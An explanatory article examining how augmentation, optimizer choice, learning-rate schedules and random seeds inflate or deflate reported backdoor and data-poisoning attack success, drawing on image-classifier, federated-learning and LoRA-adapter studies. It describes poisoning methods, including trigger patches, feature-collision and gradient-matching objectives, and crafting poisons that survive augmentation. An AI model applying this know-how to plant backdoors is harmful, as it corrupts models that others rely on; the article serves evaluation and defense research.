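# How training settings and random seeds shape reported backdoor attack success

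## Backdoor attacks, training settings and who controls them

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model still works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves on inputs that contain a secret feature, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a street-sign classifier that identifies ordinary signs correctly but misclassifies more than 90% of stop signs that have a small sticker on them as speed-limit signs.

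Researchers who propose backdoor attacks test them by training a model with the backdoor and measuring how often the trigger works. The result can depend on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, several other training settings and the random seed, all of which the researchers choose. In many of the attacks they describe, the attacker would control none of these. A reported success rate therefore reflects the researchers' training choices as well as the strength of the attack.

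### A patch on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this literature, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Suppose an attacker takes 500 training images that show no airplanes, paints a white 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner of each, and relabels them all "airplane". The poison count is then 500 and the poisoning rate is 1%. The victim (the party that trains a model on this data) trains as usual, unaware of the change. Training favors features that predict the labels, and the white square predicts "airplane" almost perfectly, so the network learns it along with wings and fuselages. The trained model classifies ordinary images about as well as it would have without the poison, but it classifies a frog as an airplane when someone adds the square to the image.

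This is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changed the labels. In a clean-label attack, every label stays plausible and the attacker alters only the inputs, for instance by poisoning pictures that really show airplanes.

Two numbers describe the result. Let f be the trained model, T the clean test set of inputs x with true labels y, and t the target label.

Clean accuracy = (number of x in T with f(x) = y) / (number of x in T)

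ASR = (number of x in T with y ≠ t and f(x + trigger) = t) / (number of x in T with y ≠ t)

ASR stands for attack success rate. In the example, the denominator is 9,000 because it excludes the 1,000 test airplanes. A model that classifies 8,730 of the patched images as airplanes therefore has an ASR of 97%. Researchers in federated learning (explained below) call ASR "backdoor accuracy" and clean accuracy "main task accuracy".

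The condition y ≠ t, which excludes test inputs that already belong to the target class, is easy to overlook. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) states it explicitly, while other papers leave it vague. Without it, a model trained on clean data would show an attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10 if the target class were airplane, just by correctly classifying airplanes with the trigger added. Even with the condition, the rate for a clean model is above zero because ordinary mistakes count as successes. It was 4.2% for Kurita and colleagues' unpoisoned sentiment classifier.

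### The training settings

Training lowers the loss, a number that is large when the model's predictions are wrong, by changing the model's weights in many small steps. At each step the computer takes a handful of examples, works out the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and moves the weights the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The *optimizer* is the rule for this step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula directly, usually with momentum, a running average of past gradients that speeds up movement in a consistent direction. Adam also keeps a running average of squared gradients and uses it to give each weight its own step size. The *learning rate* sets how far the weights move at each step, and the *batch size* is the number of examples used to compute each gradient. One *epoch* is one pass through the training set,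 so with batches of 128 an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 391 steps. *Weight decay* pulls every weight slightly toward zero, which discourages reliance on a few very large weights. *Data augmentation* alters the training images at random each time they are used, most commonly by mirroring them or by shifting and cropping them a few pixels. The *random seed* is the number that starts the random number generator. It fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples, the random augmentations and, in many experiments, which samples the attacker poisons.

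The *schedule* sets how the learning rate changes during training, and changing it can shift clean accuracy by more than two percentage points. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public test bench of 20 attacks and 32 defenses. Its default schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly along a cosine curve over 100 epochs. For three attacks (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), it instead uses sudden drops at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400, which were designed for runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. In a 100-epoch run, the learning rate therefore never drops. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) trained models under both schedules with at most ten poisoned images, too few for a working backdoor. Switching WaNet to the cosine schedule raised clean accuracy from 91.50% to 94.18%, and switching BadNets to the schedule that never drops lowered it from 93.71% to 91.09%. These differences are in clean accuracy,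 not ASR, but they are larger than many of the gaps that authors use to rank methods.

### Four threat models

A threat model describes what the attacker can do and what the attacker knows. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, the model's weights and the source code. It lists knowledge of the victim's training settings separately. This distinction matters because an attacker who knows that a victim trains with SGD at a learning rate of 0.1 can tailor the poison to those settings but cannot make the victim use them.

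In a **data-only poisoning attack**, the attacker adds samples to the training set and controls nothing else. The victim chooses every training setting, and the victim's computer generates the random seed. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They reached an attack success rate above 90% on face recognition with about 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000.

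In attacks through outsourced training or a published model, the attacker does the training. In Gu and colleagues' version, a customer specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights and checks their accuracy on private test data. As long as the model passes that check, the attacker can do anything, including poisoning the data, changing the learning rate or batch size, or writing the weights by hand. An attacker who publishes a LoRA adapter, a small file of weight changes that users download and merge into a public language model, has the same freedom.

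**Fine-tuning of a pretrained model.** The attacker chooses the settings for the poisoning stage and publishes the poisoned model, which the victim then fine-tunes on a new task with their own settings. Kurita and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a search for weights that still carry a backdoor after the victim's fine-tuning, and assume that the attacker does not know the victim's learning rate or optimizer. Fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. When they used IMDb film reviews as a stand-in for the victim's own review data, plain poisoning left an ASR of only 14.5%, while a method that penalizes conflict between the poisoning gradient and the fine-tuning gradient kept it at 99.8%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews as the stand-in, plain poisoning already reached 100%.

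In federated learning, many participants, often phones, each train a copy of a shared model on their own data, and a central server averages their changes into the next version. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the attacker full control of one or a few participants, including their data, number of epochs, learning rate and the weights they send back. The attacker controls neither the averaging nor the training of honest participants. Malicious and honest clients therefore have separate training settings, and the server chooses those of the honest clients. These settings affect the attack because honest training after the attack tends to erase the backdoor. Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measured this effect directly.

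### The control test

In an attack paper, the same researchers write the attacker's code and train the victim model, so nothing in the experiment itself stops them from setting the victim's learning rate to whatever makes the attack look best. This can happen unintentionally, for example when they inherit a training recipe from an earlier codebase. The threat model they declare determines whether the choice is fair. A training setting is attacker-favorable only if the attacker they describe could not have chosen it.

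The attacker in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) publishes a poisoned LoRA adapter. Such an attacker could try several learning rates and release the adapter with the highest ASR among those that still do their official job well. A real attacker would run the same search, so the resulting ASR is a fair measure of the threat, however finely it was tuned.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) found that the baseline setups of several well-known attacks train the victim without the usual flips and crops. An attacker who can only add images to a dataset cannot turn off this augmentation. If a paper's threat model has such an attacker but its experiments omit augmentation, and that choice raises ASR, the reported figure applies to a more powerful attacker than the one in the threat model.

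The remaining threat models divide in the same way, setting by setting.

| Stated attacker | Setting that the authors tuned to raise ASR | Attacker-favorable? |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer of an outsourced model | Batch size | No, the attacker runs the training |
| Publisher of pretrained weights | Learning rate while planting the backdoor | No |
| Publisher of pretrained weights | Learning rate of the victim's fine-tuning | Yes |
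| Malicious federated client | Epochs on its own device | No |
| Malicious federated client | Learning rate of the honest clients | Yes, the server sets it |

Some victims do train without augmentation, and security research is supposed to look at worst cases. But the worst case usually covers what the attacker might know and do, not mistakes the victim might make. This is the sense in which NIST recommends studying fully informed attackers. An ASR of 99% against victims who skip augmentation is a legitimate finding, but reporting it without that condition is misleading.

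An attacker-favorable setting will fail the test, but a setting can fail it without favoring the attacker, because the victim has to use some learning rate and researchers have to choose one for the victim. To be attacker-favorable, a setting must also raise ASR above what a reasonable victim would see. Deciding what is reasonable takes some judgment, but the natural reference point is a recipe the victim would tune for clean accuracy, which researchers can compute.

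An attack's threat model can change while its name stays the same. In their BadNets experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues sometimes had to change the step size and batch size before the training error would converge. They noted that their attacker could do this, which was true because the attacker was an outsourced trainer. Wu and colleagues, like most later authors, class BadNets as a data-poisoning attack, in which the attacker does not control training, so the same change would be made by the researchers and not the attacker. Attacker control over the settings doesn't make two results comparable, either. WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware assume an attacker who runs the training and could therefore choose the unusual schedule they are given in BackdoorBench, but comparing their clean accuracy with that of BadNets still compares the schedules as much as the attacks.

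### What one ASR figure leaves out

ASR depends on the poison, the training settings and the seed, and a single reported figure gives its value for one combination of the three. If the reported ASR is 95% for a new attack and 60% for an old one, a reader cannot tell whether the poison improved, the victim models were trained differently, or one of the runs had a lucky seed.

Who controls the random seed also matters. An attacker who publishes models can train ten poisoned models with different seeds and release the best, so the best of ten runs is a fair measure of that attack. An attacker who only poisons data gets one training run, on the victim's machine, so the relevant measure is the attack's success across many seeds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that an attack that only sometimes installs the backdoor is still dangerous, which seems right as a claim about security. This also makes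 it important to know how often the attack works, which can't be determined from one run.

Clean accuracy does not reveal either problem. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports one setting, run with five seeds, in which a neural network's clean accuracy was 0.984 ± 0.002 but its ASR was 0.277 ± 0.352. Weaker versions of the same attack had an ASR of 0.101 with almost no spread, which looks like the floor for that target label. Four runs at that floor and a fifth at about 0.98 would produce this mean and standard deviation. The table doesn't list individual runs, so this is inferred from the arithmetic. If it is right, an author who had trained only once would have reported either a failed attack or a near-perfect one, depending on the seed.

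## Data augmentation and the choice of optimizer

A common data augmentation recipe for CIFAR-10 mirrors each picture left to right half of the time, pads it with four blank pixels on every side, and cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. The cut shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. The network therefore trains on many versions of each image, which improves its accuracy on new images. The recipe also alters the poisoned images, because the victim doesn't know which ones they are.

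### How flips and crops weaken an attack

Cropping can cut off a patch, and flipping can move it. In the earlier example, the patch is a 3-by-3 white square in the bottom right corner. The crop shifts the image horizontally by up to four pixels in either direction, and all nine shifts are equally likely. A shift of one or two pixels to the right cuts off part of the square, and a shift of three or four removes it. Downward shifts have the same effect. Of the 81 combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts, 25 (31%) leave the square whole and 32 (40%) remove it completely. Flipping then moves whatever remains to the left side half of the time. In test images the square is whole and in the bottom right corner, but only one in 162 training views, on average, shows it whole in that exact position.

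This doesn't have to ruin the attack, because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position and can recognize a square that has moved. Cropping hurts clean-label attacks more than dirty-label ones. When a crop removes the square from a frog that the attacker labeled "airplane", the network can fit that label only by memorizing the image, so the square remains by far the easiest feature to learn whenever it is visible. If the image is a real airplane, removing the square just leaves the network another ordinary airplane to learn from. Even without crops, a network can fit correct labels with little reliance on a trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found that patching even 25% of the target class's correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images produced an ASR above 50% for only one of the ten classes.

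Augmentation also disturbs perturbations that the attacker computed for exact pixels. In a feature collision attack, for example, the attacker takes a base image from the class they want the model to output and solves

poison = the x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β‖x − base‖²

Here f(x) is the feature vector of image x, the list of numbers from which the network's last layer chooses a class. The first term pulls the poison's features toward those of the target, the image the attacker wants misclassified, and the second keeps the poison looking like the base image. A network trained on the poison then tends to give the target the base image's label. But the attacker optimizes the poison for one arrangement of pixels, so if the victim mirrors it or shifts it by two pixels, its features change and may be far from the target's.

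Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that feature collision can depend heavily on the target image's exact pixels. When they mirrored the image at test time and left the poisons unchanged, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 7%.

### Four attacks, retested

The same paper is the main source of evidence that augmentation changes reported success. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created the original experiments for four well-known attacks, then changed one component at a time.

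Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, are triggerless. They make the model misclassify one chosen test image, which the attacker doesn't alter. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, call these training-only attacks for that reason. The other two are backdoor attacks that need a patch at test time. The re-created baselines were:

- **Feature collision:** 50 poisons, made as described above. The victim has a small AlexNet (an early convolutional network) already trained on CIFAR-10 and trains all of it for 20 more epochs on the same data plus the poisons.
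- **Convex polytope:** 5 poisons whose features surround those of the target image. The victim has a ResNet-18 (a modern standard network) already trained on CIFAR-10 and retrains only its last layer, on 50 images per class.
- **Clean-label backdoor,** the attack of Turner and colleagues: 500 poisons. The attacker perturbs correctly labeled images so that they are hard to classify, then adds a 3-by-3 patch in the lower right corner. The victim trains a narrow ResNet from scratch.
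- **Hidden-trigger backdoor:** 800 poisons with no visible patch, whose features match those of images that do carry an 8-by-8 patch. The victim retrains the last layer of another AlexNet.

They ran 100 trials of each attack, drawing the starting model, the target image and the classes at random. Their success rate is the share of trials that succeeded. For the two backdoor attacks, this differs slightly from the ASR defined earlier, which averages over thousands of test images in one trained model.

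They also listed the settings that the attacks' inventors had tested. In the table below, "yes" means the setting appeared somewhere in the original experiments. Normalization rescales pixel values to a common average and spread. A white-box attacker has the victim's exact model, a grey-box attacker knows only its architecture, and a black-box attacker knows neither.

| Attack | Normalization | Augmentation | SGD | Victim's training | Attacker's access | Smallest pixel-change limit (of 255) |
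|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | No | No | No | Last layer, or whole pretrained network | White-box | None |
| Convex polytope | Yes | No | No | Last layer, or whole pretrained network | Grey-box, black-box | 25.5 |
| Clean-label backdoor | No | Yes | Yes | From scratch | Black-box | 8 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | No | Yes | Last layer | White-box | 8 |

Three of the four attacks had never faced a victim who augments. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the victims normalization, flips and crops, and SGD, every attack lost much of its success:

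| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Re-created baseline | With normalization, augmentation and SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | No | 92% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | No | 88% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 86% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Yes | 59% | 11% |

They concluded that the attacks may be much less effective against a real practitioner than their inventors claimed. The drops are far larger than the standard error, which is at most five percentage points for a rate measured over 100 trials.

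### What the retest isolates

Schwarzschild and colleagues give convex polytope's reduced success rate as 19.09% in the main text but 12% in the appendix. A success rate over 100 pass-or-fail trials must be a whole percentage, so the 19.09% must come from a different number of trials (21 successes in 110 would produce it) and may be left over from an earlier run. Either way, the rate fell sharply from 88%.

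Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalization and augmentation together, so either could have caused the drop. Normalization had almost no effect on ResNet-18's clean accuracy, which was 87.05% without it and 87.10% with it, but it may still have affected the attacks. The hidden-trigger backdoor gives the cleanest comparison because its inventors already used normalization and SGD, as do all the networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues list for this attack. Augmentation is therefore the only apparent change, and the fall in the attack's success rate from 59% to 11% is the best single estimate of the effect of flips and crops.

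It is less clear how augmentation caused that drop. The appendix describes normalization and augmentation as additions to pretraining. For feature collision, convex polytope and the hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisons enter only after pretraining, when the victim adapts the network. If the victim didn't augment during that later stage, the poisons were never cropped or flipped, so cut patches and shifted pixels can't explain the drop. It would then come from the pretrained network itself, plausibly because training on shifted and mirrored images makes a network less sensitive to fine pixel patterns, and its features therefore harder to steer. The clean-label backdoor doesn't have this ambiguity because its victim trains from scratch on the poisoned images.

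The clean-label result has a different weakness because it comes from an outdated trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a patch in one corner, but Turner and colleagues had already reported that a one-corner patch is "essentially ineffective" when the victim augments, and had designed a replacement for this case. The fall from 86% to 1% is real for the one-corner version, and any paper that tests that version without augmentation will overstate its threat. But the fall is weak evidence about the attack that Turner and colleagues recommended against victims who augment.

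The choice of network also matters, and the victim makes it in all four attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced the AlexNets and the narrow ResNet with ResNet-18 and kept the other baseline settings, the hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to 18%. When they made feature collision poisons on an AlexNet and used them against a ResNet-18, only 4% of trials succeeded.

Architecture also affects how often simple dirty-label patches work, though the size of the effect varies by dataset. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, put a black square on mislabeled images. On a dataset of flower photographs, the square worked 75% of the time on ResNet-50 and 33% on NasNet-Mobile, a small network for phones. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 74% and 67%. They stopped each run when accuracy stopped improving,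 so NasNet-Mobile trained for 26.5 epochs on average and ResNet-50 for 14.6. Part of the gap may come from this difference in training length.

### Adam against SGD

The original experiments on feature collision and convex polytope used only victims pretrained with Adam. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison, but their results support this for only one of the two attacks. With normalization and augmentation, convex polytope succeeded in 37% of trials against Adam-trained victims and 12% against SGD-trained ones, while feature collision's success rate rose from 42% with Adam to 51% with SGD.

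The nine-point rise for feature collision is within the noise, since each rate has a standard error of about five points and the difference has one of about seven. The 25-point fall for convex polytope is more than four times its standard error of about six. SGD therefore weakened convex polytope but had no clear effect on feature collision.

In these figures, augmentation and normalization account for most of the drop in attack success. With Adam still in use, they lowered the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 42% and that of convex polytope from 88% to 37%, about 50 points each. Switching to SGD lowered convex polytope's rate by another 25 points.

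Even the convex polytope result can't be attributed to the optimizer alone, because the Adam and SGD setups also used different learning-rate schedules. The resulting networks also differed in accuracy. The AlexNet used to test feature collision reached 82.36% test accuracy and 90.35% training accuracy with Adam, compared with 85.91% and 98.77% with SGD. The Adam-trained network had not finished fitting its training data, so the comparison partly reflects how fully each network was trained. The same check isn't possible for convex polytope, because the paper's accuracy tables don't include an Adam-trained ResNet-18.

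Feature collision and convex polytope are both triggerless attacks, so the comparison doesn't directly show how the optimizer affects a backdoor. Truong and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated this, and they listed SGD, Adam and AdamW (a variant of Adam that handles weight decay differently) as future work. Their experiments with regularizers, which discourage overfitting, used only Adam. Without a regularizer, a black square trigger worked 82% of the time on average, so Adam doesn't prevent a dirty-label backdoor. They didn't run the same experiment with SGD, so we can't tell whether Adam helped the attack.

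### The accuracy that an unaugmented victim gives up

Whether the missing augmentation favored the attacker depends on what a reasonable victim would do. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured their networks' clean accuracy, averaging each figure over ten trained models. All the networks below use normalization, and within each row the other training settings are the same.

| Network | Clean accuracy without augmentation | Clean accuracy with augmentation |
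|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.10% | 94.96% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.04% | 93.36% |
| AlexNet (feature collision, Adam) | 74.45% | 82.36% |
| AlexNet (hidden trigger) | 77.35% | 84.30% |

Without augmentation, a ResNet-18 loses almost eight points of accuracy and makes about 2.6 times as many mistakes. Turner and colleagues found a similar gap with a different ResNet, which reached 87% without augmentation and 92% with it. Flips and crops take almost no effort to add, so anyone tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier for accuracy would use them. The original feature collision, convex polytope and hidden-trigger experiments therefore used a setting that favored the attacker, intentionally or not.

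The choice of network raises the same problem. An AlexNet with 74% accuracy was far behind other CIFAR-10 models when these attacks appeared, and a victim could gain about 20 percentage points by switching to a ResNet-18 trained with data augmentation. A high success rate against such an AlexNet shows that the attack works on a victim who has made several poor choices at once.

### Attacks that anticipate augmentation

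An attacker who can't turn off augmentation can still anticipate it and design the poison to survive it, which is allowed under a data-only threat model.

The four-corner trigger of Turner and colleagues is the simplest example. They copied the 3-by-3 pattern into all four corners of the image and mirrored each copy to match its corner. Flipping the image therefore leaves the trigger unchanged, and a crop that damages one corner leaves at least one other intact. With "frog" as the target class, the one-corner and four-corner triggers performed about equally without augmentation. With flips and two-pixel crops, the one-corner trigger stopped working, while the four-corner trigger did better than it had without augmentation.

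They explain the improvement by saying that augmentation makes learning harder, because the network must classify every altered version correctly, and that this pushes it toward the trigger as a shortcut. They didn't test this directly, but it fits their finding that the network's loss on the poisoned images stayed high throughout training when the trigger was removed, so the network was relying on the trigger and had not learned the images themselves. The result contradicts any general rule that augmentation lowers ASR. For this trigger, leaving out augmentation would have understated the attack's success.

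They then tested all ten target classes with augmentation and a fainter version of the four-corner trigger. The attack worked with at least 300 poisoned images (0.6% of the training set). Poisoning with the faint trigger and using the full-strength one at test time raised ASR to nearly 100% wherever ASR with the faint one had exceeded 20%.

Moving the trigger to four corners is no use to a triggerless attack, whose poisons are pixel perturbations. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found another way to protect these. Their attack, gradient matching, perturbs a small set of training images so that training on them pushes the weights in the direction that would misclassify the target image. The attacker takes a trained network and minimizes

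1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target image with the attacker's chosen label, g_poison is the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their true labels, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. If the two gradients point the same way, each step the victim takes to fit the poisons also moves the model toward the attacker's goal.

To make the poisons survive augmentation, the attacker augments them while optimizing them. At each step, the attacker's program randomly shifts, crops and sometimes flips every poisoned image, computes the gradient on the altered version, and backpropagates it through the alteration to the original pixels. The final perturbation therefore has to work across many randomly altered versions of the image.

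The effect was large. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained eight fresh victim models for each of ten randomly chosen targets:

- When neither the attacker nor the victim augmented, the attack succeeded every time.
- When only the victim augmented, success fell to 32.5%, with a standard error of 12.27 points.
- When both did, success was 91.25%, with a standard error of 6.14 points.

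In a fourth test, the attacker used eight networks to compute the poisons, which gave 78.75%. The paper's table lists this as a test against victims who don't augment, which would make eight networks worse than one. But the caption presents the eight networks as an alternative to augmented crafting, so the table entry is probably a misprint and the victims probably did augment.

The same poisons could be reported as 100% or 32.5% effective depending on whether the victim used data augmentation, which the attacker doesn't control. But testing only an unadapted attack against a victim that uses augmentation would underestimate the threat, because a small change to how the poisons were crafted recovered most of the lost success. The success rate that matters for security is that of an adapted attack against a realistic victim. These victims also trained using SGD with momentum, weight decay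 and a falling learning rate, so SGD by itself does not protect against triggerless poisoning.

Tools that let people poison their own photographs to defeat facial recognition have developed in a similar way. Goldblum and colleagues report that researchers found one such tool, Fawkes, ineffective against real-world systems. A later tool, LowKey, evaded commercial systems by using data augmentation, larger datasets and several surrogate networks to compute its perturbations. LowKey changed all of these at once, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from augmentation.

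### Mixing images as a defense

Flips and crops are mild alterations. Mixup and CutMix are stronger and combine pairs of training images. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels, so a picture that is 70% airplane and 30% frog gets the label "70% airplane, 30% frog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to the area each image covers.

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, proposed strong data augmentation as a defense and reported that it greatly reduces the threat from both triggerless and backdoor attacks, including attacks adapted to it. Other defenses reduce accuracy more. Geiping and colleagues had tried differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any single example, and had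 to give up more than 20% in validation accuracy to push their attack's success below 15%.

In an experiment in *DP-InstaHide* (2021), CutMix protected against patches better than mixup did. The attacker patched either some or all of the training images in the target class. CutMix reduced the attack's success in both cases, from 98.3% to 14.1% in the most aggressive setting. Mixup helped only when the attacker patched part of the class.

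A likely reason is that Mixup preserves the link between patch and label, while CutMix weakens it. Suppose every airplane in the training set has a white square in its corner. If Mixup blends 30% of an airplane picture with another picture, the square appears at 30% strength and the label is 30% airplane, so the square's strength still predicts the label. CutMix might paste a frog rectangle over 60% of the airplane picture and miss the corner, which leaves the square at full strength but makes the label only 40% airplane. In other pictures the rectangle covers the square while the label is still partly airplane. Over many such mixtures, the square predicts the label less reliably.

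Borgnia and colleagues also reported that CutMix raised validation accuracy by 9% in the backdoor experiment. Much of this gain is probably accuracy that the attack had removed. Turner and colleagues found that when they poisoned every image in the target class, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified all the ordinary images of that class. In a ten-class dataset, this lowers accuracy by about ten points. If the attacker in Borgnia and colleagues' experiment also patched the whole class, CutMix would raise accuracy by about nine points by making the network learn the class's ordinary features. This explanation fits the finding in *DP-InstaHide* that models trained on poisoned data with CutMix are about as accurate as models trained on clean data.

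Mixing can also happen inside the network, as in Manifold Mixup, which blends the hidden representations of two images and their labels in the same proportion. Truong and colleagues tested it and three other regularizers on their black square attack, training 50 models for each. The other three lowered average ASR, in the best case from 82% to 51%, but Manifold Mixup did not. The attacker had poisoned only a tenth of the target class, and according to *DP-InstaHide*, ordinary mixup should help in that situation. The two results don't directly conflict because the experiments differ in several ways. For example, Truong and colleagues mislabeled their poisons and mixed images at the last hidden layer instead of at the pixels. Still, it is unsafe to assume that any given variant of mixup will work against a particular attack.

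CutMix has also worked in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) tests i-CutMix, a version for this kind of training, on datasets with 0.5% or 1% of images poisoned. i-CutMix reduced ASR to a low level and gave better clean accuracy than PatchSearch, a defense that finds and removes poisoned images. Combining i-CutMix with either PatchSearch or the paper's own removal method improved on the removal method alone.

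All of this evidence on CutMix concerns triggers that sit in one place, or attacks that rely on small pixel perturbations. A trigger that covers the whole image would be harder to cut out. Truong and colleagues tested one such trigger, a faint pattern of gray stripes, and on CIFAR-10 it had an ASR of 90% on ResNet-50, compared with 74% for the black square. A cropped or flipped picture still has stripes, and a pasted rectangle hides only some of them. However, their regularizer experiments used only the black square, so they don't show whether mixing would have weakened the stripes.

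## The learning rate and its schedule

In a federated learning experiment, the attacker picks one learning rate and the server announces another for the honest clients. Lachnit and Karame found that attack papers often use an ad hoc rate for the honest clients, and that this choice strongly affects how long a backdoor survives.

### The A3FL schedule

Their example is A3FL, a 2023 attack in which the malicious clients keep adjusting the trigger to anticipate how the shared model will change. Training proceeds in rounds, and only some of the clients take part in each. In the original A3FL experiments, the honest clients' learning rate declines slowly from 0.02 after round 1,500, then drops abruptly to 0.002 when the attack begins. If the attack begins at round 2,000, the schedule's formula gives a rate of about 0.013 just before the drop, so the honest clients would then be training at about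 15% of their previous rate.

The drop in the learning rate protects the backdoor by making the honest clients' updates smaller, so they overwrite less of it. These clients' data contains no triggers, so training on it does not reinforce the backdoor and can overwrite part of it.

To measure how long a backdoor lasts, researchers use its lifespan, which counts the rounds it survives after the attacker stops. For an ASR threshold γ, Lachnit and Karame define it as

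lifespan(γ) = (last round in which ASR > γ) − (round in which the attack ends)

If an attack ends at round 2,100 and ASR is last above 50% at round 2,400, the 50% lifespan is 300 rounds. *Neurotoxin* (2022) proposed the measure in a slightly different form, which stops the count the first time ASR falls below the threshold. The two versions can give very different results. If ASR dips to 48% at round 2,140 but recovers and is last above 50% at round 2,400, the lifespan is 40 rounds by the *Neurotoxin* rule and 300 by the other. *Chameleon* (2023), which describes another attack built for durability, adopted lifespan as its measure, and *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for federated backdoors, uses it with a 50% threshold.

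Lachnit and Karame reran A3FL and changed only the honest clients' learning rate, which they held constant at 0.02. The average ASR after the attack fell by about 42%, the 50% lifespan by up to 79%, and clean accuracy by up to 9.7%. They don't say whether the ASR and accuracy figures are relative changes or percentage points.

The rerun changed both the honest clients' learning rate and its ratio to the malicious clients' rate. During the original attack, A3FL's honest and malicious clients both trained at 0.002. The rerun raised the honest rate to 0.02 but left the malicious rate unchanged, so the attacker trained at a tenth of the honest rate. A real attacker would see the announced rate and could raise their own to match, so some of the 42% may come from the attacker not adjusting their rate.

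By the control test, the abrupt drop looks attacker-favorable. It helps the backdoor last, and a server wouldn't know when to make it because it doesn't know when an attack begins. But a low rate late in training is normal. Lachnit and Karame cite earlier work showing that federated averaging needs a falling learning rate to converge, and the lost clean accuracy suggests that a constant 0.02 was a poor choice for the main task. An attacker who can see the announced rate could also wait to attack until it is low. The fair comparison is with a schedule that the server tuned for clean accuracy and that doesn't react to the attack.

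The question also affects papers that use A3FL as a baseline. In *Infighting in the Dark* (2024) and *SPA* (2025), attackers are active from round 2,000 to 2,100 and training continues to round 3,000. Both found that A3FL kept its ASR high for the remaining 900 rounds while most other baselines faded quickly. Both attribute this to A3FL's design, which may well be right, but an honest-client learning rate as low as 0.002 would help any backdoor persist. These lifespans are also lower bounds, because the backdoor still worked when training ended. When Lachnit and Karame ran A3FL with its original settings and no defense, its lifespan was 1,000 rounds, which was as long as they kept training.

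### Learning rates in 15 attack papers

Lachnit and Karame surveyed the field to find out whether A3FL was unusual. They searched the dblp bibliography for papers on federated learning that concern backdoors, attacks, defenses or poisoning, and kept the 182 from highly ranked conferences between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 31 proposed a new backdoor attack on the standard form of federated learning, in which clients hold different examples of the same kind of data and train in synchronized rounds. Twenty of the 31 had public code, and 15 of those attacked classification models.

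They recorded each paper's settings for CIFAR-10 where it had them, and used the code's value when the code and the paper disagreed. The learning rates were:

| Honest clients' rate | Papers | Malicious clients' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.1 in three papers, 0.05 in three, 0.005 in one |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.001 |
| Starts at 0.02, falls 0.2% per round | 2 | Same as honest |
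| Rises, then falls (A3FL, Chameleon, Neurotoxin) | 3 | 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02 |

The fixed learning rates for honest clients span a factor of 100. Honest clients' other settings vary much less. Nearly every paper uses a momentum of 0.9 and two local epochs, so each honest client passes over its own data twice per round. Malicious clients' local epochs range from 1 to 15. Lachnit and Karame take this as a sign that authors tune the attacker's settings and inherit those of the honest clients.

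Like A3FL, Chameleon ties the honest clients' learning rate to the attack window, switching it to 0.005 when the attack ends. Neurotoxin's honest rate rises to 0.2 by round 500, then falls linearly to a floor of 0.0001 at about round 2,000. In an attack launched after that point, the honest clients' rate would be 200 times lower than the attacker's 0.02.

In the first four rows of the table, the malicious rate is never higher than the honest one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain why an attacker might want a low rate, even if a higher one gives a client more influence. Their attacker trains slowly to find a backdoored model that stays close to the current shared model, so that the update doesn't look anomalous. In later rounds, however, the honest participants' higher rate moves the shared model away from the attacker's version, and the backdoor's accuracy drops. A higher malicious rate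 prevents the initial drop but can produce a model that is easy to spot.

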